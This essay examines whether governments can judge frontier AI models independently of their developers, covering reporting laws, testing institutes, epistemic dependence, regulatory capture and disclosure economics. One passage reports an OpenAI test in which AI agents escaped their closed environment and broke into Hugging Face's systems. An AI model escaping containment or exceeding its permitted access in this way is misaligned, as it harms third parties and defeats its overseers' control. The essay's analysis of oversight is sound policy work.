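# Whether governments can understand frontier AI independently of its developers

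## How governments learn about frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them, and most people use them through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments are interested in these models because a model that writes good software can also find security holes in other people's software, and because there are similar worries about biological weapons. Most of what officials know about these abilities comes from the developers, which train the models and control access to them.

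Definitions of frontier AI differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside inspection of AI companies, includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, instead sets a threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations in training, with a separate category of "large" developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million (McGuireWoods, *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). Outsiders can estimate how much computation went into a model, but the developer has the records.

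To train a model, a developer passes enormous amounts of text, code and images through a network of adjustable numbers called weights. Thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, changing the weights slightly at each step to improve the network's predictions. The finished weights are in effect the model, so anyone with the file and enough chips could run it. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through long problems and operate other software.

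Developers don't program a model's abilities by hand, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do. These tests are called evaluations, and they include sets of mathematics problems and simulated company networks for the model to break into. Developers also add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running filters that block them. When they release a model, they normally publish a system card, which reports their tests and safeguards, and sell access to the model over the internet. Some developers let anyone download the weights, but the most capable models generally stay on their developers' servers.

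The developer sees a model first. Its staff can test a partly trained version months before there is a product, and they have the training records and failed experiments. The company also decides whether and when to release the model.

### The public bodies

The main American testing body, part of the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name matches an executive order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence service for electronic communications,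 has deep expertise in breaking into and defending computer systems. That expertise is directly relevant to Executive Order 14409, which singles out models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, is a government research body that tests frontier models, sometimes before release. It is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees compliance with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand documents and run its own evaluations.

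Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have also passed laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports under SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, enforceable from January 2027, has an office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), which EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* places within the state's Department of Financial Services. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in late September that DIGIT had made its first full-time hire.

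### The channels

Officials in these bodies learn about frontier models in seven main ways.

| Channel | What reaches officials | Who decides what they see |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A showing of what a model can do, or of a safeguard at work | The developer picks the task, the model version and the moment |
| Documents | System cards, safety frameworks, risk summaries | The law may set the headings; the developer runs the tests and writes the text |
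| Test access | A chance to question the model, sometimes with safeguards reduced | The developer grants access; officials can often choose the questions |
| Purchases | Experience of a product in an agency's daily work | Officials choose the use; the developer chooses what to sell |
| Security reviews | Results of classified testing before release | Officials set the classified criteria; the developer supplies the model |
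| Incidents | Damage or strange conduct that shows up outside the company | No one plans it, though the explanation often comes from the developer |
| Whistleblowers | An employee's account or papers | The employee |

Demonstrations, documents, test access, purchases and security reviews all provide developer-mediated information, meaning information that reaches a government only after the developer has produced, selected or permitted it. Such information can still be accurate, whether it is a truthful system card or a damaging result from a government team's tests on a borrowed model. Governments can also learn from incidents and whistleblowers without the developer's permission, but officials cannot schedule these, and they tend to come late.

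### One model, from training to release

Suppose a large Californian developer begins training a model called Heron in January. Officials may know that the company has been renting many chips, since large data centres are hard to hide. They can also read its safety framework, a general statement of how it manages severe risks. If the company plans to sell Heron in Europe, the AI Act requires it to notify the Commission once the training computation passes a set threshold. The AI Office may therefore learn that a large model is coming, but it learns this from a figure the company supplies.

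By April, Heron is good enough for the company's own engineers to use. A developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the model is later released, is called internal deployment. SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, provides a way for large developers to send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A state official may therefore read a summary that the company wrote of its own assessment. Once New York's law takes effect, DIGIT will receive something similar every quarter.

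In May the company invites officials to a demonstration, where Heron finds a flaw in a widely used program and writes a repair for it. The officials correctly conclude that Heron can do this. They do not know how many programs it failed on, or whether it would have written an attack just as readily, unless someone asked and the company answered.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply CAISI with versions that have reduced or removed safeguards. These versions matter because testers can learn little about what a model could do if someone got round its refusals when it refuses every dangerous request. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports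 that, with the deals announced that month, CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

For the first time, officials can learn something about Heron that its developer did not tell them, because they write a question, run it and read the answer themselves. But the company still chose which version to send and when. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. If Heron's cyber abilities are strong enough, a classified security review may follow, and some officials will then know things that their colleagues in other agencies may not.

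According to Brookings, California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before releasing or modifying a frontier model. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists the required contents as the release date, the languages the model handles, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, including their results and the role of third parties. Developers may put all of this in the system card. The law sets few requirements for the quality of the underlying work. An analysis by the California State Assembly noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

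A model's release gives officials more independence from its developer than any document does. Before Heron's release in August, officials needed the company's agreement each time they wanted to examine it. Now an agency can buy access like any other customer and ask the model its own questions without identifying itself. However, it gets the version with safeguards on, and the company can change that version at any time.

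California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger; New York will allow 72 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents in confidence through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and New York's attorney general has publicised a portal for whistleblowers in the technology industry. How much employees will use such portals depends on their legal protection, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed the group it protects. This is a serious weakness if, as the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so that enforcement will rest on media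 reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

### When the model does not wait

Heron's story is simpler than real development because it has one model that stays much the same while officials take their turns. Developers usually have several models. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. An accelerated environment is an internal setting in which unreleased models help do the research, so conditions change faster than they do outside.

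A test that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026 is a current example of how such a setting looks from outside. The company was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased internal research model. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives the dates. In late May, an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their closed test environment. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and staff let the test continue. In July, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and did much of the damage within 13 hours. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees did not know about the break-in for several days. The company published its technical account on 26 August, three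 months after the first sign.

These agents were taking a test, not doing OpenAI's research, so the case is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research, but it is more informative about reporting rules. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported California's position that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and Constantin doubted that Europe's reporting rules applied to an unreleased model at all. The public learned of the model's conduct because another company was the victim. Everyone has had to rely heavily on OpenAI for the explanation, including the claim in its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that an "internal-only research model" was mainly to blame.

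### Two quick answers

Can a government that learns in these ways understand frontier AI independently of its developers? Its understanding is independent if the government would have reached a different judgement had the developer's account been wrong or incomplete.

Governments depend on developers for much of what they learn about frontier AI, because the company has the model, the records and most of the people who understand them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise. It describes SB 53 as a law that trusts them to manage their risks while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. But a company that controls access to its model doesn't control every result. A tester can ask a borrowed model a question the developer never thought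 of, and Hugging Face's servers did not belong to OpenAI. Governments can also hire their own researchers and build their own testing centres. In November 2026, New York announced a centre of about 80 researchers, with computing power from a state programme, to test leading models independently. "The stakes are just too high to take them at their word," Governor Kathy Hochul said of developers, in News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). It is unclear how much the centre can learn about models that nobody outside a company can reach.

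Experts also move into both government and AI companies. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has gone to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI. A government can recruit from this pool, but the people it hires will have got much of their understanding of the technology from the same few companies.

Regulators in older fields also rely on industry, but they usually have other ways to get or check evidence. Drug regulators mostly read trials that manufacturers ran and paid for, which is acceptable partly because they can inspect the trial sites and ask for the data on individual patients. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with cars, which the federal road-safety agency crash-tests itself before analysing and publishing the data. The agency can buy the same car from a dealer that any customer would get.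 No one can buy an unreleased AI model, and a model on sale may behave differently next month under the same name. Brundage and colleagues judge that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Whether officials can check a frontier model in comparable ways depends on the channel through which they learn about it, and on whether it has been released.

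## What makes an understanding independent

People call a government laboratory "independent" when it runs on public money, employs only civil servants, publishes what it likes, or can learn about AI models without relying on their developers. A laboratory can meet the first three conditions and still know nothing about an unreleased model beyond what the developer has sent it.

Financial independence means that the developer does not pay for the work. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove bias, because companies may have funded the more promising drugs, but anyone who read only the company-sponsored work would have had a much more favourable picture of the field.

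An evaluator is institutionally independent when it answers to someone other than the developer, so the developer cannot dismiss its staff or stop it from publishing. Few private evaluators of frontier models have this independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) notes that outside evaluations typically happen when a company agrees to them or commissions and pays for them, and that the company controls the terms in both cases. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" privileges, and tensions over publishing the findings soon followed.

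An evaluator has independence of method if it has design authority, meaning that it decides what to test, how to score it and how to interpret the results. An agency that reran a developer's own tests on government computers would have very little design authority.

Independence of evidence is the hardest kind to get. An evaluator has it when the developer's mistakes would not also affect the evidence the evaluator relies on. UK AISI has public funding, its own staff and its own tests, but it can test a model before release only if the developer supplies it.

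An evaluator may also need independence from its own government, because ministers may hope that a developer will build data centres in their country, or a defence ministry may want to buy the model. Kalkar and colleagues warn of both "industry and ideological capture", and guarding against one can make the other more likely. A testing unit inside an intelligence service has secure computers and a budget that no company can withdraw, but politicians can suppress its results more easily than a university's. A university laboratory can publish against a minister's wishes, but it may run its tests on free credits from the developer.

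### The argument from a single source

The case against relying on developer-mediated information starts from the earlier definition of independence, which applies whether or not anyone meant to mislead:

1. A judgement about a model is independent only if it would change were the developer's account wrong or incomplete.
2. If all of a government's evidence passes through the developer, many errors and omissions in the developer's account would change neither the evidence that officials see nor their judgement.
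3. A judgement that rests only on such evidence is therefore not independent where those errors and omissions are concerned.

Suppose that the biologists at the company behind Heron, the invented Californian model, questioned it clumsily and missed that it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. This would be an honest failure of elicitation, the testers' term for getting a model to show the most it can do. The company would report in the system card that Heron lacked the ability, just as it would if Heron really did lack it. Officials who had read only the card would reach the same judgement in both cases.

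The requirement that a judgement change when the developer's account is wrong is too strict if taken literally, because no agency would notice every error and many errors don't matter. It makes more sense to treat independence as a matter of degree and to assess it separately for each question. For example, an agency that has run its own attacks with Heron can judge the model's hacking skills independently while depending completely on the company for what it knows about the training data.

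The requirement is also necessary but not sufficient, because a judgement can differ from the developer's for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Barnett imagines a student who rolls a die before each exam question and copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. If she is good at the subject, he will usually be right, and his answers will sometimes differ from hers, but anyone who has already seen hers gains nothing from seeing his. Similarly, a regulator that marked down every developer's safety claims by a fixed amount would be suspicious but not independent. An agency whose own tests confirm everything in the system card, however, may be fully independent.

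The premise that many of a developer's errors would go undetected holds better for some channels than for others. A system card consists of sentences the developer wrote, whereas a borrowed model's answers to a new question do not depend on what the developer believes about the model. Officials with test access may well find out if the card is wrong about Heron's hacking, but they probably would not find out that the company had sent them an older version or had a stronger model it had not mentioned.

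Officials can sometimes catch errors from documents alone, such as when two reports contradict each other. They can also infer bad news when a company withholds information, as economists' models of selective disclosure predict, provided they know what it could have disclosed. Penalties for false statements deter lies, but they cannot make a company correct a mistake it has not noticed. The argument is therefore nearly decisive against a judgement based on the developer's documents, but much weaker against one based on officials' own tests of a borrowed model.

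### Trust among experts

A more general objection is that everyone who relies on experts is in the officials' position. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layman can rationally believe something without having any evidence for it, if he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layman may be unable to carry out the expert's inquiry, or even to follow it. Hardwig points out that if this made his belief irrational, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

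Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then split into five geographic groups to search the pictures for 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig argues that someone who tried to avoid all such dependence would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

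He is right that separate testing would not end a government's dependence on experts. Independence from the developer is a much narrower aim than thinking for oneself, and a minister who believes UK AISI rather than a developer still has to take someone's word. Hardwig makes the same point about patients who ask other doctors about their own, which extends their reliance on experts instead of ending it.

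But Hardwig also allows a layman to refuse to defer, for example when the expert has an interest in the outcome or won't admit a mistake. He adds that bias matters less among fellow experts, because they can test each other's arguments and the biased ones "will be found out". One of the physicists expected another group to produce a better measurement within three years. No other group can do this for an unreleased frontier model, because even rival developers with the skill don't have access to it. Its developer has a large commercial interest in the answer, and most of the people who could find a mistake work for the company. Hardwig's argument therefore gives only weak support for trusting developers about their private models, because it relies on experts checking each other, which hardly happens with those models.

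### Ten reports and one test

Some invented numbers show how much a separate check can add. Suppose an official starts with odds of 4:1 that Heron is acceptably safe, which is a probability of 80%. The developer then publishes a favourable report. It would publish one with probability 0.95 if Heron were safe. If Heron were not safe, it would still publish one with probability 0.5, because its tests might miss the problem or its staff might read a borderline result generously. Under Bayes's rule, the official multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

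4 × (0.95 ÷ 0.5) = 4 × 1.9 = 7.6

The odds are now 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. The official is right to feel more confident, since even a report from an interested party is some evidence.

Next, the report's conclusion appears in a ministry briefing, a consultant's summary, an allied government's memo and several newspapers, until the official has ten documents that all describe Heron as safe. Someone who counted each as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 1.9 ten times and get about 2,450:1. The correct odds are still 7.6:1, because all ten would have contained the same conclusion even if the developer had been wrong.

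Goldman proves the general point. He asks how a novice should treat experts who agree with each other. Let H be the claim in question, and let X and Y stand for two experts' endorsements of it. The weight of both endorsements together is

[P(X if H) × P(Y if X and H)] ÷ [P(X if not H) × P(Y if X and not H)]

If the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when H is false as when it is true, the two terms containing Y are equal and cancel out, leaving only the weight of the first expert's opinion. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". The chance of following could be 80% or 40%, as long as it is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong. To add anything, the second expert must be more likely to agree when the first is right. This can happen if the second made a separate observation, or examined the first one's reasons critically and could have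 rejected them.

Suppose a government team runs its own test, which a safe model would pass with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, regardless of what the developer had reported. If Heron passes, the odds that it is safe rise from 7.6:1 to 34:1, or 97%. If it fails, the official multiplies 7.6 by 0.1 ÷ 0.8 and gets 0.95, or roughly even odds. The failure illustrates independence better because it lowers the official's confidence from 88% to about 49% despite the developer's favourable report, which no number of restatements of that report could have done.

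The test loses much of this value if it tends to miss the same flaws as the developer's own tests. If the government team borrowed the developer's questions, for example, a flaw that the developer missed might also get past the team with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2. A pass would then bring the odds only to about 11:1.

This can happen even if nobody copies anybody. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts. The rule is right 90% of the time and they never misapply it. Even if they all discovered the rule separately, their unanimous verdict on a chicken is worth no more than one person's, because anyone who knew the rule could have predicted that they would agree. Ten national institutes that ran the same public benchmark on the same model would likewise produce little more evidence than one institute would.

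*When experts disagree* (Coady 2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett discusses a related objection from Jennifer Lackey, that a student who checks that her neighbour is good at logic before copying his answer gives an onlooker some extra reason to believe it. Barnett replies that the reason comes from the checking, and that the onlooker would have it even if the student had then fallen ill and missed the exam.

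Suppose a regulator inspects the developer's test procedures before endorsing its report. If the inspection would have caught half of the wrongly favourable reports and never rejected a correct one, the endorsement doubles the odds that the report is correct, to about 15:1. If the regulator would have endorsed the report whatever it found, the endorsement does not change those odds.

The same arithmetic also supports the best argument for relying on developers, which is that a dependent judgement can be better founded than an independent one. If a company were so careful that it would publish a favourable report on an unsafe model only 5% of the time, its favourable report alone would raise the odds to 76:1, well above the 34:1 that came from a less careful company's report and a government test together. But officials have to know whether the figure is 5% or 50%, and they can't learn this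 from the company's own reports.

Goldman suggests looking at track records, since anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens when an expert predicted it would. A regulator could compare what a developer said about its earlier models with what customers and outside testers found once they had them. The comparison would help officials decide how far to trust the developer's claims about new models.

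### Capture without bribery

Officials who know all this can still come to share a company's view. The classic theory of regulatory capture, as Engstrom (2013) describes it, starts from the premise that an industry with a lot to lose organises more easily than a public whose members each lose a little. Newer theories describe how an industry can shape what a regulator believes without buying anyone's support.

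In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the legal scholar Wagner (2010) studies how the US Environmental Protection Agency makes pollution rules. The agency must consider every comment it receives, and the law sets no limit on how long or technical the comments can be. Companies send memoranda, data, petitions and threats of litigation. Groups with less money cannot keep up with the reading and eventually drop out, so the agency hears only from the well-funded side. Wagner calls this information capture, and argues that it can happen even to officials who are determined to resist it, and even when the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

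Regulators of frontier AI more often have too little information than too much to sort through, but either problem leaves them relying on the company to tell them what matters. Information capture, in a broader sense than Wagner's, covers any such dependence on an industry for facts and framing. Her account is also a warning about laws that simply demand more disclosure, because longer system cards could leave officials more dependent if nobody outside the company has the time and knowledge to dispute them.

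After the 2008 financial crisis, James Kwak proposed three mechanisms of cultural capture. According to ProMarket's summary, regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. All three mechanisms could operate in frontier AI, where testers and developers come from the same small pool of people and move between the two roles.

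Cultural capture, in which regulators absorb the industry's views, is hard to show. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible explanations, and that there is little data on such things as how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he had found it difficult to distinguish cultural capture from "plain old ideology". An official who favours light regulation may have absorbed that view from the industry or held it all along.

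Meredith Whittaker's idea of structural capture, as summarised in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), is that researchers who need a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future access, even if the company never censors anything. A government institute that tests models by voluntary agreement faces the same pressure, because a developer it had embarrassed could send the next model late or not at all.

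Daniel Carpenter and David Moss object to accusing regulators of capture so readily on this basis. Their edited book on preventing capture opens with a section entitled "Failures of Capture Scholarship". They reserve the term "capture" for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest. An accuser therefore needs evidence of what the public interest required, what the industry did and how policy changed as a result.

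Evidence of regulatory capture is often missing. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro treats the regulation of offshore drilling before the BP oil spill as a clear case, because regulators with close ties to the industry failed abjectly, but finds it harder to judge an agency that merely adopts policies its industry favours. By this standard, a government that gets its facts about AI from developers is not necessarily captured, since the arrangement may be unintended and the resulting policy may be good. Showing that the government depends on developers only requires tracing where its evidence came from and who could have withheld it.

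### Who designs the test and who runs it

Adan and colleagues traced this for a set of real evaluations. Their framework is called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority, the latter being control of the computers, data, money and model access that a test needs. Access covers the terms on which others provide these resources, and adequacy covers whether the test is rigorous and suits the setting where people will use the model. They count evaluators as independent if they can choose what to test, publish freely and keep testing as new models appear, without risking their access. The two kinds of authority combine into four configurations.

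| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls what it runs on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | Kenya's AI safety institute labelled Kiswahili answers for a test that Singapore ran |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | African researchers tested American models through the companies' online services |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | Sunbird AI in Uganda ran its own speech-recognition study on a grant |
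| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in an exercise that others had designed |

The data come from public documents on twelve African projects between November 2022 and December 2025, and on three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. Three researchers classified each African project separately and then settled their differences by discussion.

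Uhura is the project closest to a government's usual position. Its African designers translated two question sets into six African languages and used them to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several of the co-authors worked there. The team published its results independently, but it saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and the companies could have cut off its access. Adan and colleagues rate its independence as partial. Three other projects that designed their own tests and relied on companies' credits got the same rating, and no project that controlled only the design got a higher one. Only Sunbird and a South African project called SAfriSenti, which controlled both the design and the infrastructure, were rated as highly independent. Neither needed much money. Sunbird used about 20 hours of processor time, and SAfriSenti had no outside funding.

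Adan and colleagues' definitions partly guarantee this link between independence and infrastructure, as they acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a charity's grant as the evaluator's own resource, but a company's credits as giving the evaluator partial control at best, although both run out. This distinction is reasonable if the worry is that a company will punish bad news, but it contributes to the result. They describe a pattern across twelve cases and don't claim statistical support for it.

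The joint exercises help to show whether the pattern merely reflects African poverty. In each one, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs in any of them, which puts it in much the same position as Kenya. The documents do not show whether Canada wanted a larger role. In the July 2025 exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model. Kiswahili was among the three languages with the most disagreement, and Kenya's institute, which had the Kiswahili speakers, had no control over the scorers.

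These results need some care when applied to frontier models, because the most independent evaluators worked on models that were easier to study. Sunbird and SAfriSenti tested models they had trained or adapted themselves. The 2024 pilot exercise used Llama 3.1, and Singapore's language tests in the next exercise used Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Anyone can download the weights of all three, so no developer could cut off access partway through the tests. None of the twelve African projects reported access to a model before its release or to the inner workings of a closed one.

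A national institute that borrows an unreleased model is in a weaker position than its budget suggests, because the developer chooses the version and can end the loan, even if the institute writes excellent questions and owns many chips. This is close to what Adan and colleagues call dependent innovation, where independence was partial at best. A law entitling the institute to the model would give it some of the authority it lacks, but the institute would still have to know which models to ask for.

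## What demonstrations by developers can and cannot show

An institute that borrows a model can at least write its own questions, but at a demonstration the developer chooses the task, the setting and the timing. A demonstration can be a live session, a briefing on results from the company's own laboratory or a published achievement. Officials have no say in the design of any of these, but they can still learn something from them.

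A single successful demonstration proves that a model has an ability, but no set of demonstrations chosen by the developer can prove that an ability or a fault is absent. Officials at Heron's demonstration in May could be sure that it was able to repair a software flaw, however many failed attempts the developer left out. The claim that Heron cannot help anyone make a pathogen covers every way of asking, every tool and every budget, and a developer can show only a few of these. Similarly, fifty refusals in a demonstration don't prove that Heron's safeguards would make it refuse the next request.

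Even a model's genuine failure at a task does not prove that it lacks the ability. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes researchers asking Claude Mythos Preview for a better attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Early runs ended with messages that the model had "found nothing because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models needed "a good amount of prompting" and kept telling it to look for hard findings. Within about a week, the model found a better attack on a weakened version of the cipher. If the company had stopped after the early runs, it could have honestly reported that Mythos was unable to find such an attack.

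A successful demonstration proves only that a model can do a task under the conditions of that demonstration. A model that broke into a network with an expert's hints, a thousand attempts and $100,000 of computing might be of little use to a criminal who had none of these.

### A result anyone can check

Officials can learn more from a demonstration when they can check the result without the developer's help. For example, on 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Computers use such schemes to confirm that a message or website is authentic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers in 2022 for new schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and HAWK was one of nine to reach the third round.

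HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain symmetry in the lattice could recover the key, but they had not shown whether anyone could find it. Mythos found a method for doing so. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that this method reduces the number of operations needed to break the two larger versions from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Both attacks are still far from practical. For a small version, the number fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's published code has an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

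NIST could check Anthropic's attack on HAWK without trusting the company, because anyone can make a fresh key, run the code and see whether it recovers the key. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of the public announcement, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement. Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, so they had time to consider it. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now records the withdrawal. Readers could also correct Anthropic's summary, which said the attack effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half, because the exponents in the paper's estimates for the larger versions fall by 28% and 37%.

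The AES result is much harder to check. The attack would take about 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, so nobody can run it. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month gaining confidence in the result. In a post on Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green doubts whether the claimed speedup would remain if someone worked out all the details.

Running the HAWK code can confirm a weakness in HAWK, but it shows much less about Mythos. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the model needed about 60 hours, roughly $100,000 of usage and a human partner who was not an expert on lattices. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later the same week. Daan van Gent, a cryptographer whose earlier work the attack uses, thinks that only one modest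 step had been missing. The attack is therefore strong evidence that Mythos can do useful cryptographic research, though it gives little reason to think the model can do what people cannot.

Few of the abilities that worry governments produce results that outsiders can check this easily. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where anyone can check a computer-readable proof in minutes, with engineering, biotechnology and defence, where checking lags behind. Some results are also too dangerous to publish. Anthropic could publish the HAWK attack because nobody was using HAWK, but no responsible company would publish instructions for making a pathogen so that officials could verify them.

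### What officials can infer from silence

If a developer shows only its good results, officials may be able to learn something from what it leaves out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out when this is possible. Suppose every model has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. The developer knows the score and wants officials to think it is high. It may withhold the score, but it can't lie about it, because officials can check any score it publishes.

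If officials took silence to mean an average score of 50, every developer with a score above 50 would publish. The remaining developers would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. The same reasoning lowers the figure to 12.5, then to about 6, and eventually to zero. Officials then assume that a silent developer has the worst possible score, and every developer with a better one publishes, even if no law requires it.

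Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why this can fail. He added the assumption that the developer sometimes has no information, and that officials cannot tell when this is the case. Suppose 10% of developers in the example never ran the test. A developer that did run it can now pass as one of them, and benefits from doing so if its score is below about 24. Even officials who understand this can do no better than treat silence as a score of 24, because the silent group mixes untested models, which average 50, with hidden results, which average 12. If half the developers never ran the test, a developer benefits from hiding any score below about 41.

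Dye's version is closer to frontier AI. If a developer demonstrates Heron's programming and says nothing about biology, officials may not know whether the developer has run biology tests. If a rule required a particular test, officials could infer much more from a developer's silence about it.

Officials also need to know what the developer wants them to believe. Grossman's and Milgrom's reasoning assumes that everyone agrees which results are good news for the speaker. A company may want to look harmless to a regulator and powerful to investors, so its silence about a dangerous ability could mean that the ability is alarmingly strong or disappointingly weak.

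### A misleading test with no false reports

A developer that had to publish every result could still gain from designing the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must honestly report the outcome to a judge. The example applies equally to a developer and a regulator.

Suppose that 30% of models are safe, and that the regulator approves any model it thinks at least 50% likely to be safe. With no test, it approves nothing. With a perfect test, it approves the 30% that are safe. The developer, which wants approval either way, instead designs a test that passes every safe model and a fraction *q* of the unsafe ones. After a pass, the probability that the model is safe is

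0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

This is at least 50% as long as *q* is no more than 3/7, so the developer chooses exactly 3/7. Out of 100 models, the results are:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The regulator approves 60 of 100 models even though it knows that only 30 are safe. Every report is true, and the regulator reasons correctly. A model that fails the test is certainly unsafe, but one that passes is as likely to be unsafe as safe. The test also doesn't make the regulator right more often. Without it, the regulator would reject all 100 models, including the 30 safe ones. With it, the regulator approves 30 unsafe models, so it is right about 70 models either way.

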